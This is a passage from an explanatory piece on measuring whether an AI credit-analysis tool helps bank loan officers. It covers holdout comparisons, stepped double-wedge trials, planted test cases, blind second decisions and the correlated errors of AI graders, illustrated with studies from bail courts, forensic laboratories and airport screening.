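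If the AI decided alone, it would turn down those 20, which would avoid 3 units of loss and add 1.7. It would also approve the 30 businesses that the officers refused, and nobody knows whether those would have repaid. If all 30 repaid, approving them would avoid another 3 units of loss, and the AI alone would do 4.3 units better than the officers do with its help. If all 30 defaulted, it would do 28.7 units worse. The range is 33 units wide because the result differs by 1 + ℓ for each of the 30 businesses, depending on whether approving it adds a loss of 1 or avoids a loss of ℓ.

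The two groups together can sometimes give a narrower range, because some businesses that officers refuse in one group have counterparts that officers approve in the other. In general, the width is (1 + ℓ) times

share the AI would approve − largest share seen to default − largest share seen to repay,

where both "seen" shares count only applications that the AI would approve, and each is the larger of the two groups' figures. Suppose that 35 of the 620 loans defaulted and 585 repaid, and that both figures were lower in the withheld group. The width is then 1.1 × (0.650 − 0.035 − 0.585) = 0.033 per application. The AI alone would beat the assisted officers if fewer than about 13% of the 30 would have defaulted, which the bank could check by approving some such refusals at random.

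In the bail trial, the limits were tight enough to favour the unassisted judge over the score alone when needless cash bail was counted as at least 1.78 times as bad as releasing someone who offends again. Below that ratio, the results were inconclusive. They did not favour the score alone at any ratio from 0.01 to 100. Ben-Michael and colleagues also tested Llama 3, a language model far weaker than today's, and following its recommendations would also have led to much more unnecessary bail than the judge's decisions. Because the method needs only a recommendation for each old case, a bank could test a new AI on its existing trial records before putting it into use.

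### How long the comparison takes

To estimate the difference in practice, the bank gives every application a score of 1 if it became a loan that defaulted, −ℓ if it became a loan that was repaid, and 0 if the officer refused it. The difference between the groups' average scores is the difference in loss. At ℓ = 0.1, its standard error with 1,000 applications on each side is

√(0.0435/1,000 + 0.0350/1,000) ≈ 0.009,

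where 0.0435 and 0.0350 are the variances of the scores in the two groups. The estimated harm of 0.0048 is about half of that. The bank would need about fourteen such quarters before a typical estimate lay two standard errors from zero. Adjusting for applicants' recorded details, as Ben-Michael and colleagues do, might shorten this somewhat. (At ℓ = 1, the standard error is about 0.025, and the larger effect of 0.024 would take four or five quarters.)

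Finding out whether the AI's benefit has changed takes even longer, because the bank has to estimate the benefit twice. To detect a change of 0.0048 between two periods, the desk would need about 27 quarters in each, or more than thirteen years in total. One loan desk can therefore learn roughly whether the AI helps, but it can't track small changes in the benefit from year to year. A large bank with fifty such desks could detect such changes within a few quarters.

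### Past use of the AI affects both groups

An officer in the group without the AI has still used it on thousands of earlier files. If she has lost skill as a result, her unassisted decisions are worse than they would have been if she had never used the AI, which makes the AI look better by comparison.

Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, separate the influence of past use from that of present use. Imagine four large groups of similar officers on the same date, and suppose that graders find the following percentages of their decisions sound:

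| | AI shown today | AI not shown today |
|---|---|---|
| Never used the AI before | 86 | 82 |
| Used it on every earlier file | 84 | 77 |

Wang and Baiocchi define four effects:

| Effect | Comparison | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Global | AI on every file up to and including today, against never | 84 − 82 = +2 |
| Immediate | AI for the first time today, against never | 86 − 82 = +4 |
| Habituation | AI on every file so far, against AI for the first time today | 84 − 86 = −2 |
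| Skilling | AI on every file until today but not today, against never | 77 − 82 = −5 |

The global effect always equals the immediate effect plus the habituation effect. Here, the AI helps immediately, some of that benefit fades with use, and officers who lose access to it do worse than officers who never had it.

A bank that withholds the AI from a few of its experienced users' files compares 84 with the AI to 77 without it. It would report a benefit of 7 points, although introducing the AI has improved decisions by only 2. This difference is the global effect minus the skilling effect, so any loss of skill inflates it. It does correctly measure how much worse decisions would be if the AI failed tomorrow.

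Knowing the signs of the separate effects also helps the bank decide what to do. If the immediate effect is negative and the habituation effect is positive, people need time to learn the tool, and Wang and Baiocchi suggest giving them realistic training before they use it on actual cases. If the signs are reversed, Wang and Baiocchi suggest refresher training, or showing the AI only on cases where people are likely to find it useful.

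We can also use the effects to tell whether people or circumstances have changed. The change in the global effect since the start equals the change in the immediate effect plus the habituation effect. If the AI now helps first-time users less than it once did, something other than habit is responsible, such as a different mix of applicants. Wang and Baiocchi assume that the AI itself stays the same. If a bank's supplier keeps updating the AI, the change in the immediate effect would also include the effect of those updates.

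### Why assigning the AI case by case gives biased answers

If past use of the AI affects later decisions, an officer who gets it on half her files may decide differently from both an officer who always has it and one who has never used it. Raji and Liu (2025) argue in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* that people try to decide consistently, so a judge who sees a score in only some hearings may largely ignore it even in those.

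In one of their models, an officer is more likely to follow advice she disagrees with when more of her past cases came with advice. Suppose the chance rises linearly from 20% when none of them did to 60% when all of them did, and the AI would refuse 10 percentage points more applicants than she would. If she has the AI for half her files, she follows it in 40% of disagreements, and refusals rise by 4 points on those files. If she has it for all of them, she follows it in 60%, and refusals rise by 6 points. A trial that assigned the AI to half her files at random would therefore understate by a third its influence when used on every file. In another of their models, people can respond to only so many warnings, and such a trial would overstate the AI's influence.

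Raji and Liu put such models into a simulation based on the Dane County data. For some groups of defendants, the estimated effect on decisions changed by a factor of up to ten depending on how the simulation divided the assisted cases among judges, while for white men it hardly changed. The simulation can't show that the real judge behaved like this, because it assumes the models are correct.

An earlier analysis of the trial tested for spillovers and found none. Raji and Liu point out that the test compared different orders of the same cases, but the judge saw the score in about half of them whatever the order. The test would hardly detect a habit formed by the overall share of cases with a score. Ben-Michael and colleagues used only first arrests to make the no-spillover assumption more credible, but the problem remains because the judge had still seen the score in other people's hearings.

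Wang and Baiocchi calculate how large the error becomes in a long trial for three patterns of behaviour. In their formulas, p is the share of cases shown with the AI, m is the share of cases in which the AI is right, and b is how strongly long use changes people's agreement with it. The last column uses p = 0.5, m = 0.9 and b = 0.2.

| With use, people … | Error in the estimated benefit | Example |
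|---|---|---|
| follow the AI more, right or wrong | −(1 − p)(2m − 1)b | 8 points too low |
| learn when to follow it | −(1 − p)b | 10 points too low |
| follow it less after seeing it err | +(1 − p)(2m − 1)(1 − m)b | 0.8 points too high |

In the first row, people who always have the AI end up agreeing with it 20 points more often. Nine in ten of those extra agreements are right and one in ten is wrong, so accuracy rises by 16 points. People who have the AI on half their cases develop half as strong a habit of agreeing with it, so the trial detects only 8 of the 16 points. In the model, the AI is just as accurate where people would have disagreed with it as anywhere else, which probably overstates its accuracy in those cases.

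All three errors shrink as 1 − p shrinks. If the bank withheld the AI from a tenth of its files instead of half, the error in the first row would fall from 8 points to 1.6. But these formulas leave out loss of skill, which adds another error. In the earlier example, officers who used the AI on half their files might end up halfway between the two rows, with 85% of assisted and 79.5% of unassisted decisions sound. The trial would show a benefit of 5.5 points instead of 2.

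### The stepped double wedge

To measure all four effects, an organisation has to assign the AI to people instead of cases, and some of them have to start or stop using it partway through. Medical researchers already run stepped wedge trials, which introduce a treatment to one group after another. Wang and Baiocchi's stepped double wedge also withdraws it from one group after another. Here is the smallest version for four quarters, with one officer per row:

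| Officer | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | AI | AI | AI | AI |
| B | AI | AI | AI | – |
| C | AI | AI | – | – |
| D | AI | – | – | – |
| E | – | AI | AI | AI |
| F | – | – | AI | AI |
| G | – | – | – | AI |
| H | – | – | – | – |

In the third quarter, A and B have always had the AI, and G and H have never had it. F has just started, and C has just stopped. The estimates for that quarter are:

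- global effect: average of A and B, minus average of G and H
- immediate effect: F, minus average of G and H
- habituation effect: average of A and B, minus F
- skilling effect: C, minus average of G and H.

Comparing D's later quarters with H's would also show whether lost skill comes back. Wang and Baiocchi treat each period as a single decision, but an officer decides about 500 applications a quarter and may have formed new habits by the end of it. To measure the immediate effect, the bank should therefore look at F's first few days.

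With one officer per row, the comparisons would mostly reflect differences in how good the officers are. Suppose officers' shares of sound decisions typically differ by 5 points for reasons unrelated to the AI. To detect a 2-point habituation effect in one quarter, the bank would need about 38 officers in each row, or roughly 300 in all, even before allowing for chance variation in their files. Measuring each officer against her own earlier record would reduce that number. Wang and Baiocchi also derive the best way to divide people among the rows. For four periods, their formula puts about 18% of them in the group that never gets the AI and less than 9% in the group that loses it after the first period.

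In their simulations, case-by-case assignment often had a smaller total error than the double wedge despite its bias, because it compares each person with herself. When people came to follow the AI more with use, the double wedge estimated the global effect better only in trials with more than about 175 people if the habit was strong, 833 if moderate and 3,678 if weak. But case-by-case assignment can't separate the other three effects without further assumptions about how people change.

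The loan desk has only four officers, so it can't run a double wedge alone. It could withhold the AI from a small, constant share of files and treat the result as the AI's value to its present staff. A bank with many branches could run the full design, and would do better to assign whole branches, since officers who share an office will tell each other what they think of the AI. Estimating all four effects requires people who have never had the AI, and after years of use only new recruits fit that description. The bank could choose at random which recruits get the AI at once and which wait a year, although they may respond to it differently from officers with fifteen years' experience.

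Few researchers have looked for such effects. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithm-assisted decisions published between January 2023 and June 2026. Only 51 (19%) examined whether the effect changed with repeated use or lasted after people lost access. About three quarters took place in artificial settings. The median number of decisions per person was 28, or three to four days' work for one of the loan officers. An AI tool searched for the trials and first extracted their data, and one of the two authors then corrected its entries. The count may therefore be off by a few, but that would not change the finding that few trials examined these effects.

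### What it costs

If the AI improves decisions, withholding it increases the bank's losses. In the first of the loan desk's examples, assistance reduced the loss by 12 units a quarter at the start and 20 units two years later. Withholding it from half the files would give up 6 of those units a quarter at the start and 10 two years later, while withholding it from a tenth would give up 1.2 and 2. But a smaller unassisted group gives a less precise estimate. With 200 unassisted applications a quarter instead of 1,000, the bank would need about 35 quarters instead of 14 to detect a difference of 0.0048. If the AI makes decisions worse, as in the table of 1,000 loans per group, withholding it saves the bank money.

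*Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) studies a related problem in medicine. When doctors act on a risk score, they change the outcomes used to train its next version. The paper therefore proposes that some patients receive care that the score doesn't guide. This group must be large enough to produce a good new score but no larger than necessary. The paper proves that with the right group size, total costs need grow no faster than N^(2/3) for a population of N. By that rule, a population eight times as large would have only four times the total cost. A bank that wants to monitor decisions has a different aim, but larger organisations have a similar advantage, because the number of unassisted decisions needed for a given precision hardly depends on the total number of decisions.

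### Whether it is fair

In the worked example, the bank loses more when officers have the AI, but 32 more sound businesses per 1,000 get a loan. The bank's ℓ of 0.1 counts only its own lost profit, and a baker who is refused a loan would surely set ℓ much higher. If ℓ is above 0.25, total losses are smaller with the AI. So we can't say which group is worse off without deciding whose losses count. While that is unclear, or while nobody knows whether the AI helps, assigning it at random seems fair to both groups. The bank should decide in advance how large a difference would make it stop the random assignment.

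*Judging from Empirical Research* (2017), an article in the Harvard Law School magazine The Practice, describes how the researchers running the bail trial repeatedly assured court officials that random assignment would not interfere with defendants' rights to due process and equal protection. The public defenders worried instead that an algorithm would replace the judge, and the researchers answered that judges remained free to ignore it. Software in the county's system automatically withheld the algorithm's reports in odd-numbered cases, so nobody had to decide which cases went without them.

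Assigning files by odd and even number is easy to explain, but anyone who sees a file's number knows in advance which group it belongs to. A bank can avoid this by having a computer assign each file at random once the application is complete and an officer has taken it. The bank can tell the public that it withholds the AI from some files, as long as it doesn't tell applicants which group they are in. Every file should still go through checks with a well-established benefit, such as those for stolen identities, so the bank would withhold only the AI's credit analysis and recommendation.

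### When people refuse to work without it

METR's repeated experiment with software developers shows how a comparison group without AI can fail. The original study, with data from February to June 2025, found that AI made tasks take 19% longer (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The second study began in August 2025 and included 57 developers, ten of them from the original study, and more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took an estimated 18% less time for the returning developers and 4% less for the new ones, though both confidence intervals included zero.

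METR no longer trusted these figures by the time it published them in February 2026, because developers had avoided working without AI. One developer admitted to withholding tasks from the study that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it. An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), roughly corrected for the missing tasks and developers and estimated a speedup of about 20%. It uses assumptions that lean towards a high figure and does not present 20% as a best guess.

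One of METR's ideas for a new design is to randomize by developer instead of by task, so that each person uses AI for everything or for nothing. This would leave developers less room to pick tasks, but METR expects that even more of them would refuse to take part and that the study would be less able to detect an effect. The stepped double wedge could also lose participants, because an officer who draws row H has to work without the AI for a year beside colleagues who have it, and may ask for a transfer. METR also plans to keep observing how developers use AI and to survey them with carefully worded questionnaires, neither of which requires anyone to give it up.

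Bank officers may put off unassisted files or paste them into a public chatbot. The bank should still compare files by the group it assigned them to, because dropping those on which officers broke the rules would probably remove the hardest ones. However, keeping them makes the measured difference smaller. If officers secretly used an equivalent AI on 30% of withheld files, a true difference of 0.0048 would shrink to about 0.0034, and the bank would need 28 quarters to detect it instead of 14. Preventing rule-breaking is better. The bank can allow extra time for unassisted files and leave them out of productivity targets, so that officers have less reason to avoid them.

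## Planted cases and blind second decisions

Withholding the AI shows what it contributes, but the loan desk would wait years for a clear answer because the comparison depends on which loans default. The bank can learn some things without waiting for defaults by giving its officers cases with known answers, or by having two people decide the same case and examining only their disagreements.

A planted case is a case with a known right answer, placed in the normal workflow to test whether people catch an error. The log of corrections can look stable while officers miss more and more errors, because it records only the errors they catch. With planted cases, the bank knows how many errors there were to catch because it put them there. *Human review*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, suggests "mystery shopping exercises" with deliberately misleading information as one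 way to ensure that people who review AI decisions have meaningful influence over them.

### How to build one

The bank might start from the file of a furniture maker that applied six years ago. A test writer from outside the loan desk changes the name, address and dates, and runs the current AI on the file. The AI puts the chance of default at 20% and recommends refusal. The test writer then edits the AI's analysis to count a large transfer from the owner's brother as sales, lower the chance of default to 5% and recommend approval. The bank statement still shows the transfer as a family loan, so an officer who compares it with the analysis can find the error.

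The error should be one this AI actually makes. Officers' recorded reasons for rejecting its advice are a convenient source, but they cover only the errors officers caught, and a test built from those alone would be too easy. The bank should add errors found in other ways, such as by graders or through complaints. Two senior officers then read the file without the edited analysis, and the bank uses the case only if both would refuse.

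Making a planted case look real takes more work than creating the error it contains. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how the Houston Forensic Science Center tests its own analysts. A quality team separate from the laboratory sections invents suspects, obtains real police case numbers and sends the evidence in through the police property room. The team registered staff fingerprints under false names in a local database so that a search could find them. It also warns the police officers whose names it uses, in case an analyst phones with a question. A bank that planted a fake application would similarly need dummy entries in its company records and credit checks, and a colleague ready to answer the phone as the applicant's largest customer.

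When the officer submits her decision, the software records it and closes the file before any letter or payment goes out. The bank must also exclude the file from its default statistics and from any data used to train the AI. One good reason to use invented applicants is that, if the software fails, the worst result is a letter to a business that doesn't exist. The strategy unit can't use invented cases, because its analysts would notice an assessment that nobody had asked for. It would have to plant false statements in the AI's drafts of real assessments, keep a sealed list of them, and have someone check every item on the list before the leaders see the text. Planting three errors in each of 20 drafts a year would give 60 tests, although errors in the same draft are not independent tests.

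### Scoring the catches

An officer catches the error if her final decision is right. A separate record of whether she noticed the error is also useful, because she may notice an error without acting on it. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts who rated teaching videos also saw AI ratings, some of which contained planted errors. They disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct AI ratings. But they changed their own ratings about as often after seeing a wrong AI rating (21%) as after a correct one (17%).

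Suppose officers catch 35 of 50 planted errors in one period and 25 of 50 in a later one, a fall from 70% to 50%. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.7 × 0.3/50 + 0.5 × 0.5/50) ≈ 0.096,

so the fall of 20 points is about two standard errors. With 200 cases in each period, a fall of 10 points would be just as clear. Planted cases are therefore good at detecting large changes in checking, such as the earlier fall from 60% to 30% that a better AI had hidden. With 50 cases in each period, that fall would be about three standard errors.

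The comparison is valid only if the errors stay equally hard to find. The experts in *EduPanel* caught 29% of errors when the AI's rating was two points off, 41% when it was three points off and 55% when it was four points off. A test writer who gradually moved from small errors to large ones could nearly double the catch rate even if the people being tested did not change.

The bank should also plant cases in which the AI's advice is correct. Otherwise, an officer who rejected everything would get a perfect score. The two rates together show whether officers have become worse at telling good advice from bad or have only become more trusting. The usual measure is

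d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, and a false alarm is the rejection of correct advice. If catches fall from 70% to 50% while false alarms fall from 20% to 8%, d′ hardly changes (1.37 and 1.41). These officers can tell good advice from bad as well as before, but they give the AI the benefit of the doubt more often. If the AI now makes fewer errors, that may even be the right response.

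An apparent error on a planted case also needs checking before it is counted. In Houston, an analyst reported methamphetamine in a sample that was supposed to contain only cocaine. The analyst was right, because the quality team had contaminated the sample while preparing it.

### What airports have learned

Airports have used planted cases for more than 25 years. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) reported that the US Federal Aviation Administration was adding threat image projection to its new baggage scanners. The system projects a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb onto the image of a passenger's bag. If the screener presses the alarm button, she learns at once whether the threat was a projection. If it was, she inspects the bag again without it, so the test doesn't leave a real bag unchecked. If she misses a projected threat, she sees a message saying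 that she missed it (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005, *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*).

*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, is the largest study of whether these tests measure anything useful. It covers about 1.2 million projections shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The airport also sent people through security with real prohibited items, and screeners caught these 79% of the time, less often than they caught the projections. But screeners who scored one standard deviation above average on projections had about 1.5 times the average screener's odds of catching the real items. Planted cases therefore probably overstate how many real errors people catch, but they can still reveal a change, as long as the overstatement stays about the same.

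Planted cases are less useful for judging individuals. Buser and colleagues found that separating better screeners from worse ones with even modest reliability (0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1) took roughly 100 projections per screener, and more in later years. With 50 planted cases a quarter split among the loan desk's four officers, each officer would need two years to reach 100. The desk should therefore report only the pooled rate.

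Some of the overstatement comes from tests that look unrealistic. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 projections and judged 34% of them unrealistic. In some, a bomb seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe. In others, a gun lay on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would put it. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (2025), by the same researchers, estimated that badly aligned items raised the overall catch rate by only about one percentage point. Leaving out the simplest bags lowered the rate by about ten points. For a bank, this suggests that choosing files in which an error could plausibly go unnoticed matters more than removing every trace of editing.

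### Planting changes what people expect

People miss a larger share of the things they look for when those things are rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to an urban hospital's breast screening over nine months. This raised the share of cases with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%, an increase they considered too small to affect how carefully the radiologists looked. The radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers. Months later, six of them read the same 100 cases in one session, knowing it was a study, and missed 12%. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six. The session also differed from the clinic in other ways, so the frequency of cancer may not explain the whole gap.

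In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) varied the share of test images that showed cancerous cells. They worked with a platform where people classify images of blood cells, and 20% of the real images showed cancerous cells. They mixed in test images with known answers and gave people feedback on these. When 50% of the test images showed cancerous cells instead of 20%, people missed fewer cancerous cells among the real images as well.

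Planted errors can improve the checking they are supposed to measure. At the loan desk, 50 planted errors a quarter would raise the share of files with an AI error from 10% to about 12%, which officers would hardly notice. But if the AI erred in only 1% of files, the share would rise to 3.4%, more than three times the natural rate. The test therefore changes the officers' experience more when the AI is better. A bank may welcome the extra vigilance, but it should keep the number of planted cases constant. If it doubled the number in the third year, officers might catch more errors for that reason alone, and if it stopped planting them, checking would probably decline.

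### Staff who learn to spot the tests

At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, the catch rate rose over the four years. They couldn't tell how much of the rise came from screeners getting better at finding threats and how much came from screeners getting to know the images. The airport replaced at least 10% of the images each year. In a bank, growing familiarity could hide a decline. If officers recognise a fifth of the planted cases as tests and catch all of those, a true catch rate of 50% will look like 60%.

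Houston's analysts recognised 51 of the 901 test cases they completed up to the end of 2018. The handwriting on some forms was too neat for a police officer's, so the quality team started writing with the other hand. Another clue was that several blood samples arrived together with consecutive case numbers. One examiner said that a gun "smelled familiar" and correctly guessed that it was a test, although she had never handled it before. Analysts who spot a test win a coffee shop gift card, and a wrong guess costs them a dollar. They have to explain how they knew, which helps the team improve the next test. According to Hundl and colleagues, the prize also made analysts unusually alert to the tests. A bank could let officers mark files as suspected tests, without offering a prize, and report the catch rate with and without the marked files.

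*Covert Testing* explains that once US Transportation Security Administration officers consistently discover undercover testers' methods, the testers switch to tests that are harder to detect. This is sensible for security, but it makes scores from different years impossible to compare. A bank that wants to detect drift could write 400 cases at the start, shuffle them, and use a different 50 each quarter for two years. Each quarter's set would be about equally difficult, and none of its officers would see a case twice. Before the cases run out, the bank should write a second batch and mix the two for several quarters to find out whether the new cases are harder.

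The first batch also has to be hard enough, because a test that everyone passes is unlikely to reveal a small decline. Houston's analysts completed all 901 cases satisfactorily. The programme also takes a lot of staff time. The quality team aims for test cases to make up 5% of the caseload in each section, and Hundl and colleagues think such a programme needs at least two full-time people. That is too many for a desk of four loan officers, so a bank would need one team to write test cases for many desks.

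### Poor judgment or too much deference

A fall in the catch rate from 70% to 50% can have two quite different causes. Officers may have become worse at judging applications, or they may judge them as well as ever but give way to the AI more easily. Liu (2026), in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, proposes a stress test that separates them. It uses cases in which the AI's advice is known to be wrong, and three measures:

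- B⁻, initial competence, is the share of these cases that people get right before they see the advice.
- CP⁻ is the share they get right after the misleading advice.
- Δ⁻ = CP⁻ − B⁻ is the change between the two.

The loan desk can calculate all three if officers record a first judgment on planted cases, as they do in the decision log.

| | First year | Later: judgment worse | Later: more deference |
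|---|---|---|---|
| Right before the advice (B⁻) | 80% | 60% | 80% |
| Right after the advice (CP⁻) | 70% | 50% | 50% |
| Change (Δ⁻) | −10 points | −10 points | −30 points |

Δ⁻ is also more precise because it compares each decision with the same officer's first judgment. With 50 cases in each period, the change from −10 to −30 is about 2.6 standard errors if misleading advice never turns a wrong answer into a right one.

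Liu applied these measures to existing experiments. In one, 244 people without special expertise each made 24 judgments about art, and the AI was wrong in five of them. On those five, participants were right 51.2% of the time before seeing the advice and 34.0% afterwards. In a similar study of skin conditions, the accuracy of 223 professionals fell from 51.0% to 43.9%. The professionals' accuracy fell less, but the tasks and the people were too different to show that expertise was the reason.

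Participants' initial competence can also explain differences that look like effects of the AI. In a trip-planning experiment with six versions of the task, the share of right answers after misleading advice ranged from 21% to 72%, but most of that variation existed before anyone saw the advice.

People can protect themselves from bad advice by ignoring all advice. In the art experiment, the people least harmed by misleading advice tended to do worse on the 19 judgments where the AI was right. Liu therefore recommends reporting performance under good advice alongside the stress test. This is another reason to plant cases with correct advice.

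Wrong advice can have a much larger effect in other settings. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. The review warns against applying these figures to ordinary practice. A bank, too, can learn more from changes in its own figures over time than from comparing them with somebody else's.

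### Scheduled exercises without the AI

The bank can also test unaided skill openly. Once a quarter, each of the four officers might spend a day or two deciding 25 old applications without the AI, and graders would compare the 100 decisions with agreed answers. If officers get about 80% right, the difference between two quarters has a standard error of nearly 6 points, so the exercise would reveal only a fall of 11 points or more. It would also show how the desk would manage if the AI failed for a week. (It can't measure the skilling effect, because all four officers have used the AI.)

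Officers who know they are taking a test will probably try harder than usual. *Blind testing in firearms* reports that forensic analysts may behave differently in announced tests, which can inflate their accuracy. Hundl and colleagues cite a 1977 study in which American laboratories made more errors on samples disguised as ordinary work than on announced tests. If officers have stopped reading files closely but still know how, a scheduled exercise will miss the decline.

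An unassisted exercise also can't show how people respond to bad advice. In one experiment that Liu reanalysed, participants worked on 30 chess problems with AI advice. For some of them, the quality of the advice fell from 80% to 20% after the first 20 problems. Their share of good final moves fell from 69.6% over the ten problems before the change to 20.8% over the next five, and recovered only to 32.8% over the last five. The moves they chose before seeing the advice showed no similar drop, so an unassisted exercise on the day the AI deteriorated would have missed the decline in their final moves.

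The two kinds of test are therefore most useful together. If officers catch fewer planted errors while their exercise scores hold steady, they can probably still find the errors but have stopped looking. If both fall, they may be losing the ability to find errors, which is harder for the bank to fix.

### Deciding the same case twice

Planted cases test only for errors that somebody thought of, but a blind second decision can reveal others. After an officer has decided an application with the AI, a colleague decides it again without the AI and without knowing the first decision. If the two decisions agree, they are both right or both wrong, so the case doesn't affect the difference in accuracy between assisted and unassisted decisions. A panel therefore needs to judge only the cases where the decisions differ.

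Suppose the bank does this for 1,000 applications over a year. The two officers disagree on 80. The panel decides that the unassisted officer was right in 50 of these and the assisted officer in 30. Assistance has made the decisions worse by

(50 − 30)/1,000 = 2 percentage points.

If the AI made no difference, each of the 80 disagreements would be like a coin toss, and the gap between the two counts would have a standard deviation of √80, or about 8.9. So

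z = (50 − 30)/√80 ≈ 2.2,

which would be fairly unlikely to occur by chance. Statisticians call this McNemar's test. The panel has read 80 files instead of grading 2,000 decisions, and the result is also more precise. If the bank had graded two separate groups of 1,000 with about 90% of decisions sound in each, the standard error would have been 1.3 points instead of 0.9.

Each officer should be the one using the AI in about half of her cases, chosen at random. Otherwise, unassisted decisions might look better only because better officers made them. The bank should also pick the cases for second decisions after the first officer has finished, so that she can't take extra care over them. If a second decision takes 20 minutes, 1,000 a year would take about 333 hours.

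The design is especially useful for catching omissions. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on legal AI, notes that a reviewer can check a false citation against the record, but nothing in a document shows what it leaves out. The reviewer can find a missing precedent only by doing the research again. If a fluent analysis of a bakery's accounts omits the lease that expires next year, the loan officer reading it has no reason to think of the lease, but a colleague who starts from the file might find it.

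Houston's laboratory uses blind second examinations for bullets and cartridge cases, hiding the first examiner's notes and conclusions, which the second examiner can normally see. In eight of the first 40 blind examinations, the two examiners reached different conclusions, although the laboratory's planted cases had produced no analytical errors. The examiners resolved all eight by discussion; a third would have stepped in if they hadn't. Discussion is a reasonable way to settle a case, but the examiner who gives way may have been right. A bank that wants to measure the quality of its decisions should therefore record both answers before any discussion.

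The second officer also has to work without AI, and software can't confirm that she did. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) tested detectors on research abstracts. The detectors caught fewer than 4% of the AI-written abstracts that other software had reworded to look human. Giving her a computer with no access to AI tools is a better safeguard than inspecting what she wrote.

The 2 points measure the AI's effect on one date. To detect a change, the bank has to repeat the exercise. The difference between two such estimates has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so only a change of 2.5 points or more could be distinguished from chance. More seriously, both officers may get worse together. If years of use teach everyone to judge applications as the AI does, disagreements might fall from 80 to 40 and split evenly, and the bank would see no sign of the decline. The panel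 should therefore also judge a random sample of the cases on which the officers agree, mixed with anchor cases to show whether the panel's own standards have changed.

### Who can judge the disagreements

The calculation so far assumes the panel is always right. If each verdict is instead right with probability r, whichever officer it favours, the expected number of verdicts for the unassisted officer is 50r + 30(1 − r). With r = 0.8, the true split of 50 to 30 becomes 46 to 34, the estimated harm shrinks from 2 points to 1.2, and z falls from 2.2 to 1.3. In general, random mistakes multiply the difference by 2r − 1, so a careless panel makes both harm and benefit look smaller than they are.

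Using more judges helps if their mistakes are independent. Three judges who are each right 80% of the time will reach the right majority verdict 90% of the time (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2), which raises z to about 1.8. But when only 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students in one of Epping and colleagues' datasets missed 51% of the cancerous cells on average. Majorities of seven missed even more, because a vote amplifies whatever most of the judges believe, including their mistakes.

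Experts also disagree because some cases are close, and a wrong decision on a close case costs the bank little. Fifty mistakes on borderline applications may cost less than five on hopeless ones. To account for this, each judge can estimate the applicant's chance of default instead of picking the better decision, and the bank can add up the differences in expected loss.

Judges who use the AI themselves are a greater danger, because their mistakes favour the AI's side. If ten of the 50 verdicts for the unassisted officer went the other way, the split would be 40 to 40 and the figures would no longer show the harm. The bank should reduce both decisions to the same short form, removing the AI's characteristic phrasing and anything else that shows which officer had it. It could also recruit some judges who have used the AI little, such as retired officers. To find out whether a panel leans towards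 the AI, the bank can plant some disagreements in which it knows the AI's side is wrong and an equal number in which it knows the AI's side is right.

### AI graders

An AI grader could judge all 1,000 pairs of decisions overnight, but it may make the same mistakes as the AI under review. Suppose the unassisted officer was right in 50 of the 80 disagreements because the AI had misled her colleague. If the grader repeats the AI's mistake in 20 of those 50 cases and is otherwise always right, it will mark the unassisted officer as right in 30 cases and the assisted officer as right in 50. The bank would then conclude that the AI improved accuracy by 2 percentage points, when it actually reduced accuracy by 2 points. Even if the grader repeated only 10 of the mistakes, the harm would be completely hidden. A larger sample would only make the bank more confident in the wrong answer.

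Several recent measurements suggest this is a realistic worry. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, which avoids counting models as similar merely because both are often right. Agreement was substantially higher between models from the same developer or with the same architecture, and between more accurate models. Choosing a grader from another developer should therefore help, but the benefit may shrink as models improve.

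*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared general language models with specialised models for grading work against a set of written criteria. The language models repeated nearly all of one specialised model's confident errors, even when set to high effort. A second specialised model, from a different company, made errors that correlated with the language models' errors on six of seven sets of graded work. The pattern remained when each company's more capable language model was used. The human reference grades may explain part of the overlap, because a model is marked wrong when it disagrees with a grader who was mistaken or unsure. The data couldn't separate this explanation from the effects of shared training.

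But the overlap is far from complete. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several leading models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30, but all the systems together caught 93. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. The study didn't count false alarms, and combining the findings of many systems would also combine their false alarms.

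AI graders seem to be generally weak at catching omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) found that they are poor at noticing what AI-written clinical notes leave out. None of the five kinds of remedy tested, including different wording and more votes, made the graders good enough to use on single notes. People also perform poorly at this kind of review. In an experiment the paper cites, doctors reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors, but they did about as well on omissions as on other errors.

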